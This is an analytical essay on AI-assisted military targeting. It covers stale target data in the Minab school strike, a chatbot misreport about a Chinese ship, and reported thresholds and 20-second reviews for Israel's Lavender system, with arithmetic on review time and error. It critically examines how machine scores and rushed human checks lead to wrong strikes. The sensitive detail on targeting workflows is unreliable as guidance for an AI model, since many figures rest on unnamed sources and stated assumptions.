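The school in Minab is a case where the target file did not match what was at the site. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officials and others familiar with parts of the campaign, who said the compound had probably been on a target list that the United States compiled over decades. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and public sources mentioned the school, but analysts either missed this or failed to add it to the database. The Decoder's *The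 US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military missed a note identifying one of its targets as a school.

A program that reads only the target file would give such a compound a high score, which would be correct given the evidence in the file. A program that compares new images with old ones might have detected the walls, which is why Albergotti thinks AI was unlikely to make this particular mistake. The two programs could use the same neural network but receive different data, and neither score includes the chance that the data is out of date.

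Wrong labels also make accuracy tests unreliable. Suppose that analysts mislabelled one in ten of the buildings used for both training and testing, perhaps because they mistook a certain type of warehouse for an arms store. A model that reproduces every label, including the wrong ones, will appear 100 per cent accurate, although it is right about only 90 per cent of the buildings. The danger is greater when a model identifies members of an armed group, because the labels come from earlier intelligence judgments that testers often cannot check independently.

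### One source counted many times

Analysts reasonably become more confident when several pieces of evidence agree, but how much more confident they should be depends on whether the pieces are independent. Suppose 2 per cent of the houses in a district hold weapons, so the odds for any one house are 1 to 49. A report that is ten times as likely to appear for a house with weapons as for one without raises the odds to 10 to 49, a chance of 17 per cent. Three independent reports of this kind multiply the odds by 1,000 and raise the chance to 95 per cent. If all three come from a single informant, they should count as one report and the chance is still 17 per cent, but software that treats them as independent will give a confidence score of 0.95.

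Andrew Moore, the first AI adviser to US Central Command, described a more extreme case in an interview published in November 2026. The Young Journalists Club, an outlet of Iran's state broadcaster, retells it in a commentary critical of the US military. Someone in the military suspects a house in a civilian area and thinks a black pickup parked nearby may be connected with military activity. They ask an AI system for evidence to support the idea instead of testing it. Within seconds the system returns 15,000 items that appear to support it, but the house may still be entirely the wrong target.

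This can happen without the system inventing anything, because the user asked it to collect only what fits the suspicion. The Iranian commentary rightly adds that many of the 15,000 items may rest on one original source, duplicated data or a chain of inferences that depend on each other.

Even if the 15,000 items were independent, their number alone would not make them strong evidence, because a search for support will find some for almost any house. Their strength depends on how many items the same search would return for an innocent house. In a town full of black pickups and intercepted calls, that number might be 14,000, and the 15,000 would then be only weak evidence. An analyst could estimate the number by running the same search on ten ordinary houses in the street.

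Evidence can also overlap without a shared source. In the Airwars story, Christo's file includes his social media connections to members of the opposing army, six calls to members in two weeks, and three trips near one of the army's bases. If he repairs phones in a shop across the road from the base, his job explains all three, and a model that adds points for each item counts the job three times.

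Christo's file also passes through a chain of models, and their errors build up. If five steps must all be right and each is right 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain is right 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). The last model may still give a score of 0.9, because its score assumes that the translation, name and location it received are correct.

Whole agencies can repeat one another in a similar way. HeadTopics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship* summarises an opinion article which warns that American intelligence agencies will probably rely on the same models and overlapping data, so that many of their assessments may agree while deriving from a single source. Its author also recalls that one night in 2011, President Obama's advisers gave him different estimates of the chance that Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Pakistan.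 An AI system might have combined them into a single figure of 63.7 per cent. The decimal place would have added no information, and Obama would not have seen how far his advisers disagreed or why.

### Confidence in the words of a language model

A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, can produce several numbers that people take for confidence. One is the probability it computes for each possible next word (or part of a word) as it writes, which measures how likely the wording is. If the model gives 0.60 to "launcher" and 0.35 to "rocket truck", it has split a probability of 0.95 between two ways of making much the same claim. A common phrase can also have a high probability even when the claim it expresses is false.

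A user can instead ask the chatbot how sure it is. The model generates the reply "90 per cent" as text, in the same way as the rest of its answer. The number may still be informative, and engineers can test it like any other score, by collecting many answers given with 90 per cent confidence and counting how many are right. Until they have done this for the kinds of questions intelligence analysts ask, they do not know how reliable the number is. One reason to doubt it is that companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings, and raters may prefer answers that sound certain.

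Another method is to ask the model the same question ten times and count how often the answers agree. Disagreement is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence because all ten answers come from one model and often from one file. If the file misnames a chemical, the model may repeat the wrong name all ten times.

Often a finding has no confidence score, and the reader judges it by the format of the document. CNN reported such a case from spring 2026, during the war with Iran. An analyst at US Special Operations Command entered intelligence about a Chinese ship's cargo into a chatbot, which wrongly identified the material as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The chatbot had combined public information with secret intercepts, according to the Hindustan Times' account of CNN's report, *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. The analyst then used AI again to format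 the finding as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were in the air before officials found the error on a closer look at the report. CNN's sources are unnamed, the Pentagon did not respond to its questions, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. If the account is right, the second use of AI probably did as much damage as the first, because officers are used to treating the report's format as a sign that people have checked the contents, which in this case were one chatbot's unverified answer.

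Polished text also makes smaller errors hard to find. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that the mistakes in an Air Force test of AI-written battle plans were subtle, such as a sensor unsuited to the weather. A reader needs to know both the sensor and the forecast to catch that mistake. The official who described the test expected later versions to make fewer errors, but said people would still have to check whether each plan was workable. For intelligence reports, experts in the CNN report cited by Hindustan Times say that parts of the American government use different tools under different safety standards, with no common standard for verifying what the tools produce.

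## How Israel's forces set scores and review times in Gaza

Outsiders cannot test the calibration of a rating system that an army uses in war. But Israeli officers have described how their forces in Gaza sampled one system's results, changed its score threshold and shortened the human review. This is the fullest public account of people reviewing a machine's ratings of other people, though most of it comes from unnamed sources and the Israeli military denies important parts.

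Abraham's April 2024 investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, *‘Lavender’*, relies on six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war and worked with AI that generated human targets. Dwoskin's 2024 investigation for The Washington Post, *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza*, draws on documents and on interviews with more than a dozen people, many of them unnamed. Sylvia (2025) points out in *The Israeli Military’s Use of AI in Gaza* that the military has described Lavender and Gospel in public but has not let outsiders examine either.

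### How Lavender rates people

According to Abraham's sources, Lavender uses surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents to rate almost every one of them from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be a militant. Engineers trained it on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it rates other people by how closely they resemble those members. Three people also described such a score to The Washington Post. Sources said the score rises if someone shares a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changes address and phone number, or appears by name in Hamas files.

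*Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, an interview with netzpolitik.org (Woodcock and Rehak, 2026), describes the method as positive-unlabelled learning. Engineers who use it have examples of known members but no confirmed non-members. Everyone else is "unlabelled", a group that includes both civilians and unidentified members.

Suppose 100 people have the same pattern of calls and movements, and 40 of them are on the list of known members. If the list covers half of all members with this pattern, 80 of the 100 are members, including 40 of the 60 people not on the list. If it covers four-fifths, 50 are members, including 10 of those 60. The data is the same in both cases, so engineers have to estimate how complete their list is before they can treat a rating as the probability that someone is a member.

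That was probably hard to estimate for junior fighters. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said Israel had not routinely tracked them before the war. The list may also have contained non-fighters. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers. A model trained on such a list tends to give high ratings to other people who communicate like rescue workers.

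### A threshold that moved with the demand for targets

In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of the data science and AI centre in Israel's intelligence Unit 8200, identified as Colonel Yoav, described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said his unit ranked the results and set a threshold, and that people made the final decisions. Abraham's outlets obtained footage and slides of the lecture, but Abraham does not report that the colonel called the system Lavender.

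On days when too few people had a high enough rating, B. told Abraham, "we attacked at a lower threshold." He described constant pressure from above, with people shouting at the staff to bring more targets. The definition of a Hamas operative also changed, and when it was broader, Lavender flagged police officers and civil defence workers too.

If B. is right, the number of strikes the army wanted helped to set the threshold. Killing the wrong person is just as serious when targets are scarce. A defender could argue that the lower threshold was still acceptable, and that the army set a higher one than necessary when it had more high-rated targets than aircraft. That argument depends on a minimum rating below which nobody would attack, and B. mentions none.

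He also said that the number of people marked changed constantly with the threshold and peaked at 37,000. That is about one in 62 residents. The size of the total is consistent with the IDF's (2024) description of Hamas as having tens of thousands of militants. The total includes everyone Lavender marked, whether or not the air force attacked them.

### The sample behind "90 per cent"

Abraham's sources say that officers first used Lavender only as an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people it had selected and found that 90 per cent of them were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name.

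The staff sampled people whom Lavender had already selected, so the 90 per cent figure measures precision, the share of selections that were correct. The warning that a seemingly accurate system can flag mostly civilians therefore does not apply to it. Chance is not a serious problem either, because a sample of 300 would have a margin of error of three or four percentage points.

The staff's definition of a correct identification matters more. Abraham describes the sample as a test of affiliation with Hamas, but elsewhere he treats the other 10 per cent as people outside its military wing. Hamas also governed Gaza, so a police officer could be affiliated with it without being a fighter. If the staff counted such people as correct identifications, fewer than 90 per cent of the sample were fighters. The staff also had to judge each case from Israeli intelligence, which may have contained the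 same errors as Lavender's data.

The 90 per cent figure would no longer hold once somebody lowered the threshold. TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale* is a polemical summary by Turkey's state broadcaster of a later +972 report. It estimates that about 3,700 people were wrongly marked, or 10 per cent of 37,000. This calculation is valid only if the army used the same threshold and definition for the sample as for the 37,000.

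Even when Lavender marked the right man, the army could attack someone else. A tracking program called "Where's Daddy?" alerted officers when a marked person entered his family's home. B. said that most of the mistakes happened because a Hamas member had given his phone to his son, his older brother or some other man, whom the air force then bombed at home with his family. Checking a sample of names for membership would not reveal these mistakes. If nine in ten names were right and nine in ten phones were still with their owners, about 81 per cent of the alerts would have been for real members.

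### What a reviewer could catch in 20 seconds

The figure of 20 seconds comes from B., who said he spent that long on each target and did dozens a day. In that time he checked that the target was a man, which he could tell from the voice. The military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women, so if the target was a woman, Lavender had probably made a mistake. Abraham's sources describe this as the only human check on the identity of junior targets. The expected harm to civilians was also examined.

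This kind of check can catch a phone that a man has given to his wife, but not one he has given to his brother. B. said his only contribution as a human was a "stamp of approval". Sixty checks of 20 seconds each take only 20 minutes, so unless other duties filled the rest of his shift, he could have spent longer on each man, and the checks were short because the procedure required so little.

The 20-second figure is one officer's estimate for one check on junior targets, so it cannot establish an average for the army. Later accounts overstate it. TRT Haber gives 20 seconds as the army's average review time, and Common Dreams' *Israel Accused of Using AI to Pick Iran Targets* (2026) quotes a technology journalist who states as a fact that Israel "approved kills in 20 seconds".

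Accounts also conflict on how long the practice lasted. An officer, E., said that the army mass-bombed junior militants only in the first week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. But the army reportedly approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists only about two weeks into the war. Another source said that a few weeks later, when ground brigades entered Gaza, officers began tracking everyone Lavender had marked. The short check may therefore have been normal for days or for many weeks. Abraham's sources do say that the army had stopped mass-producing junior targets by the time he published.

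### The denial and the Washington Post's account

In April 2024 the IDF told the Guardian that it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict who might be one. It said that Lavender was "simply a database" and not a list of confirmed operatives whom forces may attack. In a longer account, updated in October 2026, the IDF adds that being in the database is not enough to make someone a target. According to the IDF, an analyst must examine the evidence independently, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the result.

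Much of this denial concerns what the army's directives require, while the officers describe what people did. Both can be true if units ignored the directives. The claim that no system predicts membership is harder to reconcile with Colonel Yoav's lecture and the Post's three sources. Perhaps the military calls only the database Lavender and has another name for the model that produces the ratings. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argued in July 2024 that even a tool that only finds correlations would reasonably count as a decision-support system, and that analysts would need to know how it worked and how reliable it was.

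The Post's sources describe rules that loosened in stages. Staff originally needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to validate a prediction from Lavender. Two people said the army reduced this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people with no corroboration. Another person said that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male.

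Kahn and colleagues cite the Post's article when they say that reports of seconds-long decisions were probably incorrect and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders accepted. The article supports the second claim well, because it describes a force that lowered its own requirements, but its support for the first is much weaker. It reports that vetting a target could take from three minutes to five hours, and three minutes is nine times as long as B.'s check. But that range covers recommendations from both Gospel and Lavender, and doesn't show how long a junior target took when staff had to confirm only that he was male. The article doesn't contradict +972's figure, and one of its sources describes the same minimal check. B.'s 20 seconds could have been one step in a review that took several minutes.

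Some junior targets therefore probably did get an identity check lasting only seconds, but neither investigation shows how common this was. RUSI also takes the large number of strikes as a sign that people were not thoroughly analysing each target, but the number alone is weak evidence. The Post reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre early in the war. According to TRT Haber, Halevi told the cabinet 48 hours into the attacks that forces had struck 1,500 targets. If each soldier worked eight hours a day, the centre had about three hours of staff time per target, although its staff also had other work. Even if 1,500 was a daily figure, as Anzalone's summary says, the centre had more than an hour and a half per target.

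| Claim | Evidence | The military's position |
|---|---|---|
| Gospel suggests objects for analysts to examine | Documented in the military's own account | Confirmed |
| A system ranks people by likeness to known militants and applies a threshold | Documented in Colonel Yoav's recorded lecture | Denies that it uses AI to predict who is a terrorist |
| Lavender gives people a score for likely membership | Unnamed sources of Abraham and The Washington Post | Denied |
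| A sample found 90 per cent correct | Unnamed sources of Abraham | Its two published accounts do not mention a sample |
| Lavender marked about 37,000 people | Four unnamed officers | Denies that a kill list existed |
| Staff lowered the threshold on days short of targets | One unnamed officer, B. | Says its procedures require an individual assessment of each strike |
| A reviewer spent about 20 seconds on a target | One unnamed officer, B. | Says its directives require an independent examination |
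| Staff sometimes checked only that the target was male | Unnamed sources of Abraham and The Washington Post | Says its directives require an independent examination |
| The army cut the required corroboration from two pieces to one | Two unnamed sources of The Washington Post | Its two published accounts do not mention the number |

### Gospel and the nomination of buildings

Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) nominates buildings and other objects. The military says the system combines data from many sources and suggests that an analyst look more closely at objects that may be linked to an armed group. The analyst must then examine the basis of the suggestion. The Post describes hundreds of predictive algorithms that search intercepted messages, satellite images and social networks, and produce coordinates for tunnels, rockets and other targets.

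In one of the Post's examples, a program searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging for a buried rocket. A former officer said the tools did a week's work in 30 minutes. An analyst can check such a nomination by looking for the fabric in the photograph, but cannot confirm from a photograph that militants use a particular flat as an office.

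Neither the military nor the Post gives a threshold or an accuracy rate for Gospel, so we can't infer anything about it from the 90 per cent and 20-second figures. But the two systems may be less distinct than Abraham suggests, because the Post describes Gospel as an umbrella system that receives estimates from various algorithms.

According to the Post's sources, senior commanders often could not tell whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source, because their reports did not include that information. An internal audit had found that some Arabic-language tools misunderstood slang. A commander who knew about the audit might have wanted to treat those tools' findings with more caution, but would not have known which reports contained them.

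Thresholds also applied to estimates of how many civilians were present. A soldier told the Post that his unit had to use a simple formula for a plan to bomb about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Analysts counted the phones connected to a nearby mast to estimate how many people were in a district, then divided that estimate by the number who normally lived there. If the result was 25 per cent or less, the program showed a green light and the staff could pass the building to a commander for a decision.

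Suppose 10,000 people normally live in the district and 2,000 phones are connected. The formula gives 20 per cent, and the light is green. But if only half the people present have a phone switched on, 4,000 people are there and the true figure is 40 per cent. Young children have no phones, and batteries run out during a war. The district average could also be low even if 30 people were sheltering in one building. The soldier thought calling residents to ask whether they were at home would have been more accurate, though much slower. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

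### Individual over-trust and ordered acceptance of error

An operator who treats a doubtful rating as near certainty shows automation bias. But if a commander knows that one nomination in ten is wrong and orders staff to act on nominations without further checks, the commander is setting a policy on how much error to accept. Operators following that order could understand the software perfectly and still send the air force to the wrong homes.

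The public accounts of Lavender contain more evidence of the commander's choice. One of Abraham's sources said that the army treated mistakes "statistically". Another defended this, arguing that verifying a junior militant was not worth an officer's time, so the army had to live with the margin of error. Neither source seems to have been misled about the system's accuracy.

By B.'s account, commanders changed which homes the air force could attack by changing the limit on civilian deaths, without anyone changing Lavender. He said that in the first week staff could kill up to 15 civilians for each suspected junior militant. The limit then fell to five, which made attacks very difficult because staff could not bomb a house while the whole family was at home. Later it rose again. The military denies that it set such limits by category and says it assesses each strike individually. In 2025, Israeli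 defence officials told Ynetnews that the rules of engagement had not changed.

Even where people searched for targets themselves, standards may have fallen as low as any program's. Common Dreams' *IDF Vets*, an October 2026 summary of interviews in the newspaper Haaretz, quotes a veteran who said that reservists with no intelligence experience joined the Targeting Directorate. He said they looked for the least important targets and marked anyone who displayed Hamas symbols on Facebook.

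David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, argued in The National (2024) that if things were going wrong, it was because people had "the wrong rules", not because the machines were malfunctioning. He also warned against jumping to conclusions while the military allowed no independent access. His distinction between rules and machines is a little too simple. When a Hamas member's brother was using the member's phone, the data pointed to the wrong man and the rules did not require anyone to check, so either better data or a stricter rule could have saved the brother.

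Some individuals may also have trusted the programs too much. B. said that staff checked Lavender's results at first but later relied on them because the system was "getting it right" most of the time. Serhan (2024) reports in *Israel's Use of AI in Gaza* that Israeli officers said they sometimes defer to programs that suggest targets. RUSI says automation bias, pressure to approve targets and fatigue probably all contributed to the hurried reviews.

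These causes are hard to separate when the procedure requires only a voice check, because an officer who would have doubted the rating and one who trusts it completely both just listen for a man's voice. Automation bias would be clearer if reviewers had the underlying intelligence, enough time and the authority to refuse, and still approved nominations that the evidence contradicted. Neither investigation describes such a case in detail. The soldiers who attacked without any corroboration come closest, if the rules still required one piece of it at the time, but they may have been obeying an officer or rushing to meet a demand for targets.

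People well below the high command made some of the choices about acceptable error. One of Abraham's sources said he added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. Looking back, he considered it a serious decision that nobody senior had made.

Commanders can also over-trust a system. Approving Lavender's lists after a sample check was a policy choice based on a measured error rate. If their staff later lowered the threshold or widened the definition of an operative, and commanders still assumed that 90 per cent of the nominations were correct, they were relying on a measurement that no longer applied.

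## How much a reviewer can check in the time available

One Israeli officer said he spent 20 seconds on each junior target. A reviewer can tell in that time that a voice is a man's, but cannot read a month of phone records. The length of a review is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which checks the reviewer carried out.

### The tasks within a review

Armed forces rarely publish how long each part of a review takes. The times below are rough estimates for staff who have digital files and a good connection.

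| Task | When it is quick | When it is slow |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the location | Seconds, if the coordinates and a current image are on one screen | Up to an hour, if the target has moved and staff have to find it again |
| Look at the source evidence | Under a minute for one clear image of a tank | Hours for a man's calls, contacts and movements |
| Check the date of the evidence | Seconds, if the file shows a date for each item | Hours, if staff have to trace the source or order a new image |
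| Seek contrary evidence | A few minutes for public maps and websites | Hours or days for several agencies' records |
| Look for civilians | Minutes, with live video of an open field | Hours for a block of flats, because cameras miss people indoors |
| Consult a lawyer | Minutes, if a lawyer sits with the staff and the case is clear | Hours, if lawyers disagree or an ally must also consent |

For the covered truck beside the farm shed, an analyst might need 20 seconds to check the location, 1 minute to check the image and 10 seconds to check its date. Looking for a harmless explanation could take 5 minutes, watching the shed for people 10, and talking to a lawyer another 5. That makes about 21 minutes of work, though the review could finish sooner if the lawyer reads the file while the analyst watches the video.

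If the force allows only two minutes, the analyst can still do the first three checks, but these mostly establish that the file is consistent with itself. The analyst would need the 20 minutes that the force has cut to find a delivery schedule that explains the truck, or a family asleep in the shed.

Checking the age of the data is quick but easy to leave out. In RUSI's *The Hour That Worked*, the guest contributor Burak Oktenli writes that the strike on the school in Minab relied on data roughly nine years old, according to preliminary findings, and that no step required anyone to ask whether the data was still accurate. Peter Asaro, who studies autonomous weapons, raised the same point with AFP within days of the strike, asking "How old is the data?" Old data should lead someone to order a new image or look for other evidence, though it doesn't prove that the target is wrong.

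In this case other evidence was easy to find. The school had an active website and appeared on Google Maps, according to Vision of Humanity. A three-minute search of public sources for each of 1,000 targets would take 50 person-hours, or a ten-hour day for five people.

Oktenli blames the speed of the campaign for leaving no time to check the data. Speed is probably only part of the explanation. The compound had probably been on an American target list for years, so staff had plenty of time to check it before the war and evidently didn't.

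His argument is stronger for coalitions. Allied commanders often hold a "red card", the right to refuse to join a strike that breaches their country's rules of engagement. To use it, an officer has to see the target, the intelligence and the legal basis before the weapon is launched. If the whole process takes seconds, nobody has time to exercise that right.

### Working time and elapsed time

The time from detection to strike can fall while the time spent on review rises. Suppose a drone films a truck at noon and a missile hits it at four o'clock. The analyst may have spent only six minutes of those four hours on the file, which otherwise sat in a queue. New software might cut the four hours to 20 minutes, a fall of more than 90 per cent, and still let the analyst spend ten minutes on the file.

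Most public claims about the speed of American targeting concern elapsed time. According to Breaking Defense (2025), Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said that one targeting cell had cut the time "from sensing to target engagement" from hours to minutes in an exercise. Hvylya's *From 100 to 5,000 Targets a Day*, which draws on Katrina Manson's 2026 book about Maven, gives a similar figure for the time from detection to strike. Neither claim specifies how long anyone spent examining the evidence.

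Admiral Cooper's statement that AI turned processes of hours or days into seconds is even vaguer. Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan, a US Air Force officer, quotes it in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* and adds an example from Air Force special operations, where threat intelligence that used to take 20 or 30 minutes to reach the cockpit now takes two or three seconds. The faster delivery made crews safer, but it may not have shortened anyone's review of a target.

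Cooper spoke of "processes", which could mean searching a database or forwarding a file, but critics sometimes treat such claims as descriptions of the human decision. Vision of Humanity reports the argument that cutting targeting decisions from hours to seconds limits the opportunity for legal review, and Oktenli takes Cooper to be describing a system with almost no human deliberation left. They may be right about some targets.

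The length of a planning cycle is also a poor guide to how carefully people review targets. The American military traditionally takes 72 hours to plan a day's air sorties, and CSET, Probasco's research centre at Georgetown, thinks decision-support systems could help shorten that cycle while maintaining human judgment. Nobody spends 72 hours examining one target, so the military could shorten the cycle by reducing only waiting and coordination, leaving review time unchanged.

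Under the Army's goal of 1,000 decisions in an hour, the working time for each decision depends on the number of people. One person would have 3.6 seconds for each. The 20 people in the targeting cell that Probasco describes would have 72 seconds each, if they all did nothing else. To give every nomination ten minutes, the Army would need 167 people. Some of the decisions would be dismissals, which can be quick, for example when an object nominated as a launcher is obviously a tractor.

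The best-known rate for a single person comes from Manson's February 2024 feature for Bloomberg, in which Joey Temple, an experienced Army targeting officer, estimated that he could sign off on up to 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That is 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes. The higher figure is one officer's estimate of his best rate. Manson's podcast from the same month, Bloomberg's *Inside Project Maven, the US Military's Mysterious AI Project* (2024), does not include the estimate.

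In the podcast, Manson says that Temple at first refused even a demonstration and still made a point of playing devil's advocate. He is probably also the initially sceptical artillery targeter she describes in her interview with GZERO Media, who found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little information about why the machine had flagged each target. If so, he came to approve targets routinely despite his initial scepticism. His approvals may all have been correct, but he would have had trouble noticing a wrong one.

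### A thousand nominations, a hundred of them wrong

In a hypothetical case, software nominates 1,000 targets, and 100 of them are wrong. Reviewing all 1,000 takes 5.6 person-hours at 20 seconds each, so one person could finish in a day. At ten minutes each, it takes 167 person-hours, or about 17 people working ten hours.

Now assume that the short review catches 20 per cent of the wrong targets and the long one catches 80 per cent.

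| Time per nomination | Person-hours | Wrong targets caught | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 | 20 | 80 |
| 10 minutes | 167 | 80 | 20 |

Both catch rates are assumptions, and no public data from real operations supply better ones. On these figures, the longer review takes 161 extra hours and stops 60 more wrong approvals, or about 2.7 hours for each one. That seems worthwhile if each mistake could kill a family, but it may seem less so to a commander whose troops are under fire from the other 900 targets.

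The catch rate rises only if the reviewer uses the extra time for another check, such as opening the original intercept or searching for a school. Reviewers can also make new mistakes during a longer review. If they are tired and wrongly reject 5 per cent of the 900 correct nominations, the force loses 45 true targets.

A force that doesn't have 167 hours could spend ten minutes on each of the 300 nominations with the lowest scores and 20 seconds on each of the other 700, which would take 54 hours. If the scores are informative and the 300 include 70 of the 100 wrong targets, reviewers catch 56 of those 70 and six of the remaining 30, and miss 38. If the scores carry no information, the 300 include only about 30 wrong targets, and reviewers miss about 62 in the same 54 hours.

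### When nominations arrive faster than reviewers clear them

Twelve reviewers who take ten minutes per nomination clear 72 an hour. If 100 arrive each hour, the queue grows by 28 an hour and reaches 280 after a ten-hour shift. The last nomination in line will wait almost four hours. By then the reviewer may have to ask for a newer image, which lengthens the review and the queue.

Queues also form when reviewers can keep up on average, because nominations tend to arrive in bursts. For one reviewer, with random arrivals and reviews of randomly varying length, a standard formula gives the average time a nomination spends waiting and under review:

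average time = 1 ÷ (nominations the reviewer can clear per hour − nominations that arrive per hour)

A reviewer who averages ten minutes per target can clear six an hour. If three arrive each hour, the reviewer finishes each one an average of 20 minutes after it arrives. That average rises to 100 minutes with 5.4 arrivals an hour and to 200 minutes with 5.7, and all of the increase is waiting time. Keeping reviews careful and waits short requires reviewers who are idle part of the time, which is hard to defend in a headquarters short of analysts.

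The force can add reviewers. Seventeen would clear 102 nominations an hour, just enough to stop the queue growing. General Michael Kurilla, who ran US Central Command before Cooper, said at Vanderbilt University that data analytics and AI had let the military strike far more targets. According to Lyngaas, more data also meant that the military needed more people to review and approve targets.

It could also raise the confidence threshold until the software nominates only 72 targets an hour. Reviewers would still have ten minutes for each nomination, but nobody would check any true targets among the 28 an hour that the higher threshold excludes.

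The remaining option is to shorten each review to 7.2 minutes, which may be harmless. But if better software then triples arrivals to 300 an hour, the same twelve people have 2.4 minutes per review, and at 1,000 an hour they have 43 seconds. Shortening the review is the easiest of these changes to make without senior approval. Extra staff need a budget and a higher threshold visibly reduces the number of targets, but a reviewer who sees the queue growing can skip the public map.

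The number of strikes in Iran did not by itself force reviewers to hurry. Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Spending ten minutes on each would take 57 person-hours a day, which six people could cover in ten-hour shifts. Reviewers presumably saw many more nominations than the force struck, but even 5,000 a day, the number Manson says Maven can process, would need only about 83 people on the same shifts, and Maven had more than 100,000 users by September.

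Most of those users are not qualified to review a target in Iran, and fleeting targets don't arrive evenly through the day. Still, by this arithmetic, a large force probably has enough staff hours for ten-minute reviews. A shortage of lawyers or of people who know the district would better justify short reviews than a shortage of hours.

### Time pressure and rare errors

The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that many analysts say the risk of error rises as people get less time to review AI-derived targets. Experiments outside the military give this some support, but less than one might expect.

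In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), participants received advice from an AI system as they estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. They made 280 estimates under time pressure and 280 without it. Their reliance on the advice, measured from 0 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement), averaged 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it.

The difference is small. If we read the scale as the share of the distance that a person moves towards the advice, someone who first guesses 40 per cent and then sees advice of 60 per cent would end at about 50 without time pressure and 51 with it. The averages are also only descriptive, and greater reliance does harm only when the advice is worse than the person's own judgment. It is more worrying that average confidence barely changed, from 3.65 to 3.63 out of 5, because an officer could not have detected the greater reliance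 by asking hurried reviewers how sure they were.

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) comes closer to the situation of someone reviewing a nomination. It compared different ways of giving people AI help, including showing them the AI's advice at the start. Under time pressure, people were fastest when they saw the advice at the start, but they also over-relied on it more than on the other kinds of help. People without time pressure did not show this pattern.

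A targeting reviewer usually gets the advice at the start, because the nomination is the reason for opening the file. The experiment is therefore a reason to expect over-reliance in a rushed targeting cell, but it can't be used to estimate how much, because the participants were not officers and no lives depended on their answers.

Long shifts can also cause reviewers to miss more. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more after the first half-hour. People also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, found that people missed about 7 per cent of the objects they were looking for when half of the images contained one, but about 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred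 did.

A reviewer whose software is nearly always right is in a similar position to the people in the two experiments. After 200 correct nominations, it takes some effort to examine the next one as if it might be wrong. The comparison is inexact, because the participants were looking for an object rather than a mistake in someone else's identification, and neither experiment involved approving targets.

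More accurate software can reduce the number of wrong targets approved even if reviewers become worse at catching errors. Suppose a model produces 100 wrong nominations in 1,000 and reviewers catch 80 per cent of them, so 20 get through. If an improved model produces only ten, and reviewers catch only half of those because they see errors so rarely, five get through.

### Whether faster data handling leaves more time for judgment

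The best reply to all this is that analysts used to spend little of their time on analysis. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel and founding director of Project Maven, said in March 2026 that analysts once spent about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. They moved between disconnected systems and sometimes carried printouts from terminals in different places. Stanley says Maven has replaced eight or nine systems with one.

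By Cukor's figures, an analyst who spends two hours on a file spends about 116 minutes collecting the data and less than four thinking about it. If software collects the data in 12 minutes and the force allows half an hour per file, the analyst has 18 minutes to think, five times as long as before, and the staff can still process four times as many files.

The same reasoning makes Temple's rate look better. If he spent only 3 per cent of his two minutes per target on judgment under the old method, he had about four seconds for it. With Maven he could spend 20 of his 45 seconds per target on judgment, which is much longer.

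This argument is serious enough that critics should be cautious about treating a shorter review as a worse one. Cukor gave his percentages from memory, though, and he had spent years building the system that was meant to change them. Collecting data also had some value, because an analyst may notice that a printout is from 2017 when fetching it, but miss the age of the data behind a yellow box on a map.

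CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without sacrificing analytical rigour or the quality of judgment. It bases this on the interface, which lets people check the software's labels. Being able to reject a label is a good start, but it doesn't show how carefully people check each label before accepting it.

Commanders' demands determine how the saved time is used, and so far they have mostly asked for more targets. Newcastle University (2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI strategy as stating that "speed wins". Mark Munsell, an official at the agency that ran most of Maven, told Bloomberg that the biggest advantage was scale, because algorithms could work through so many images. CSIS describes the first day in Iran as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. If a force works ten times faster but takes on ten times as much work, the same staff have no time left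 over.

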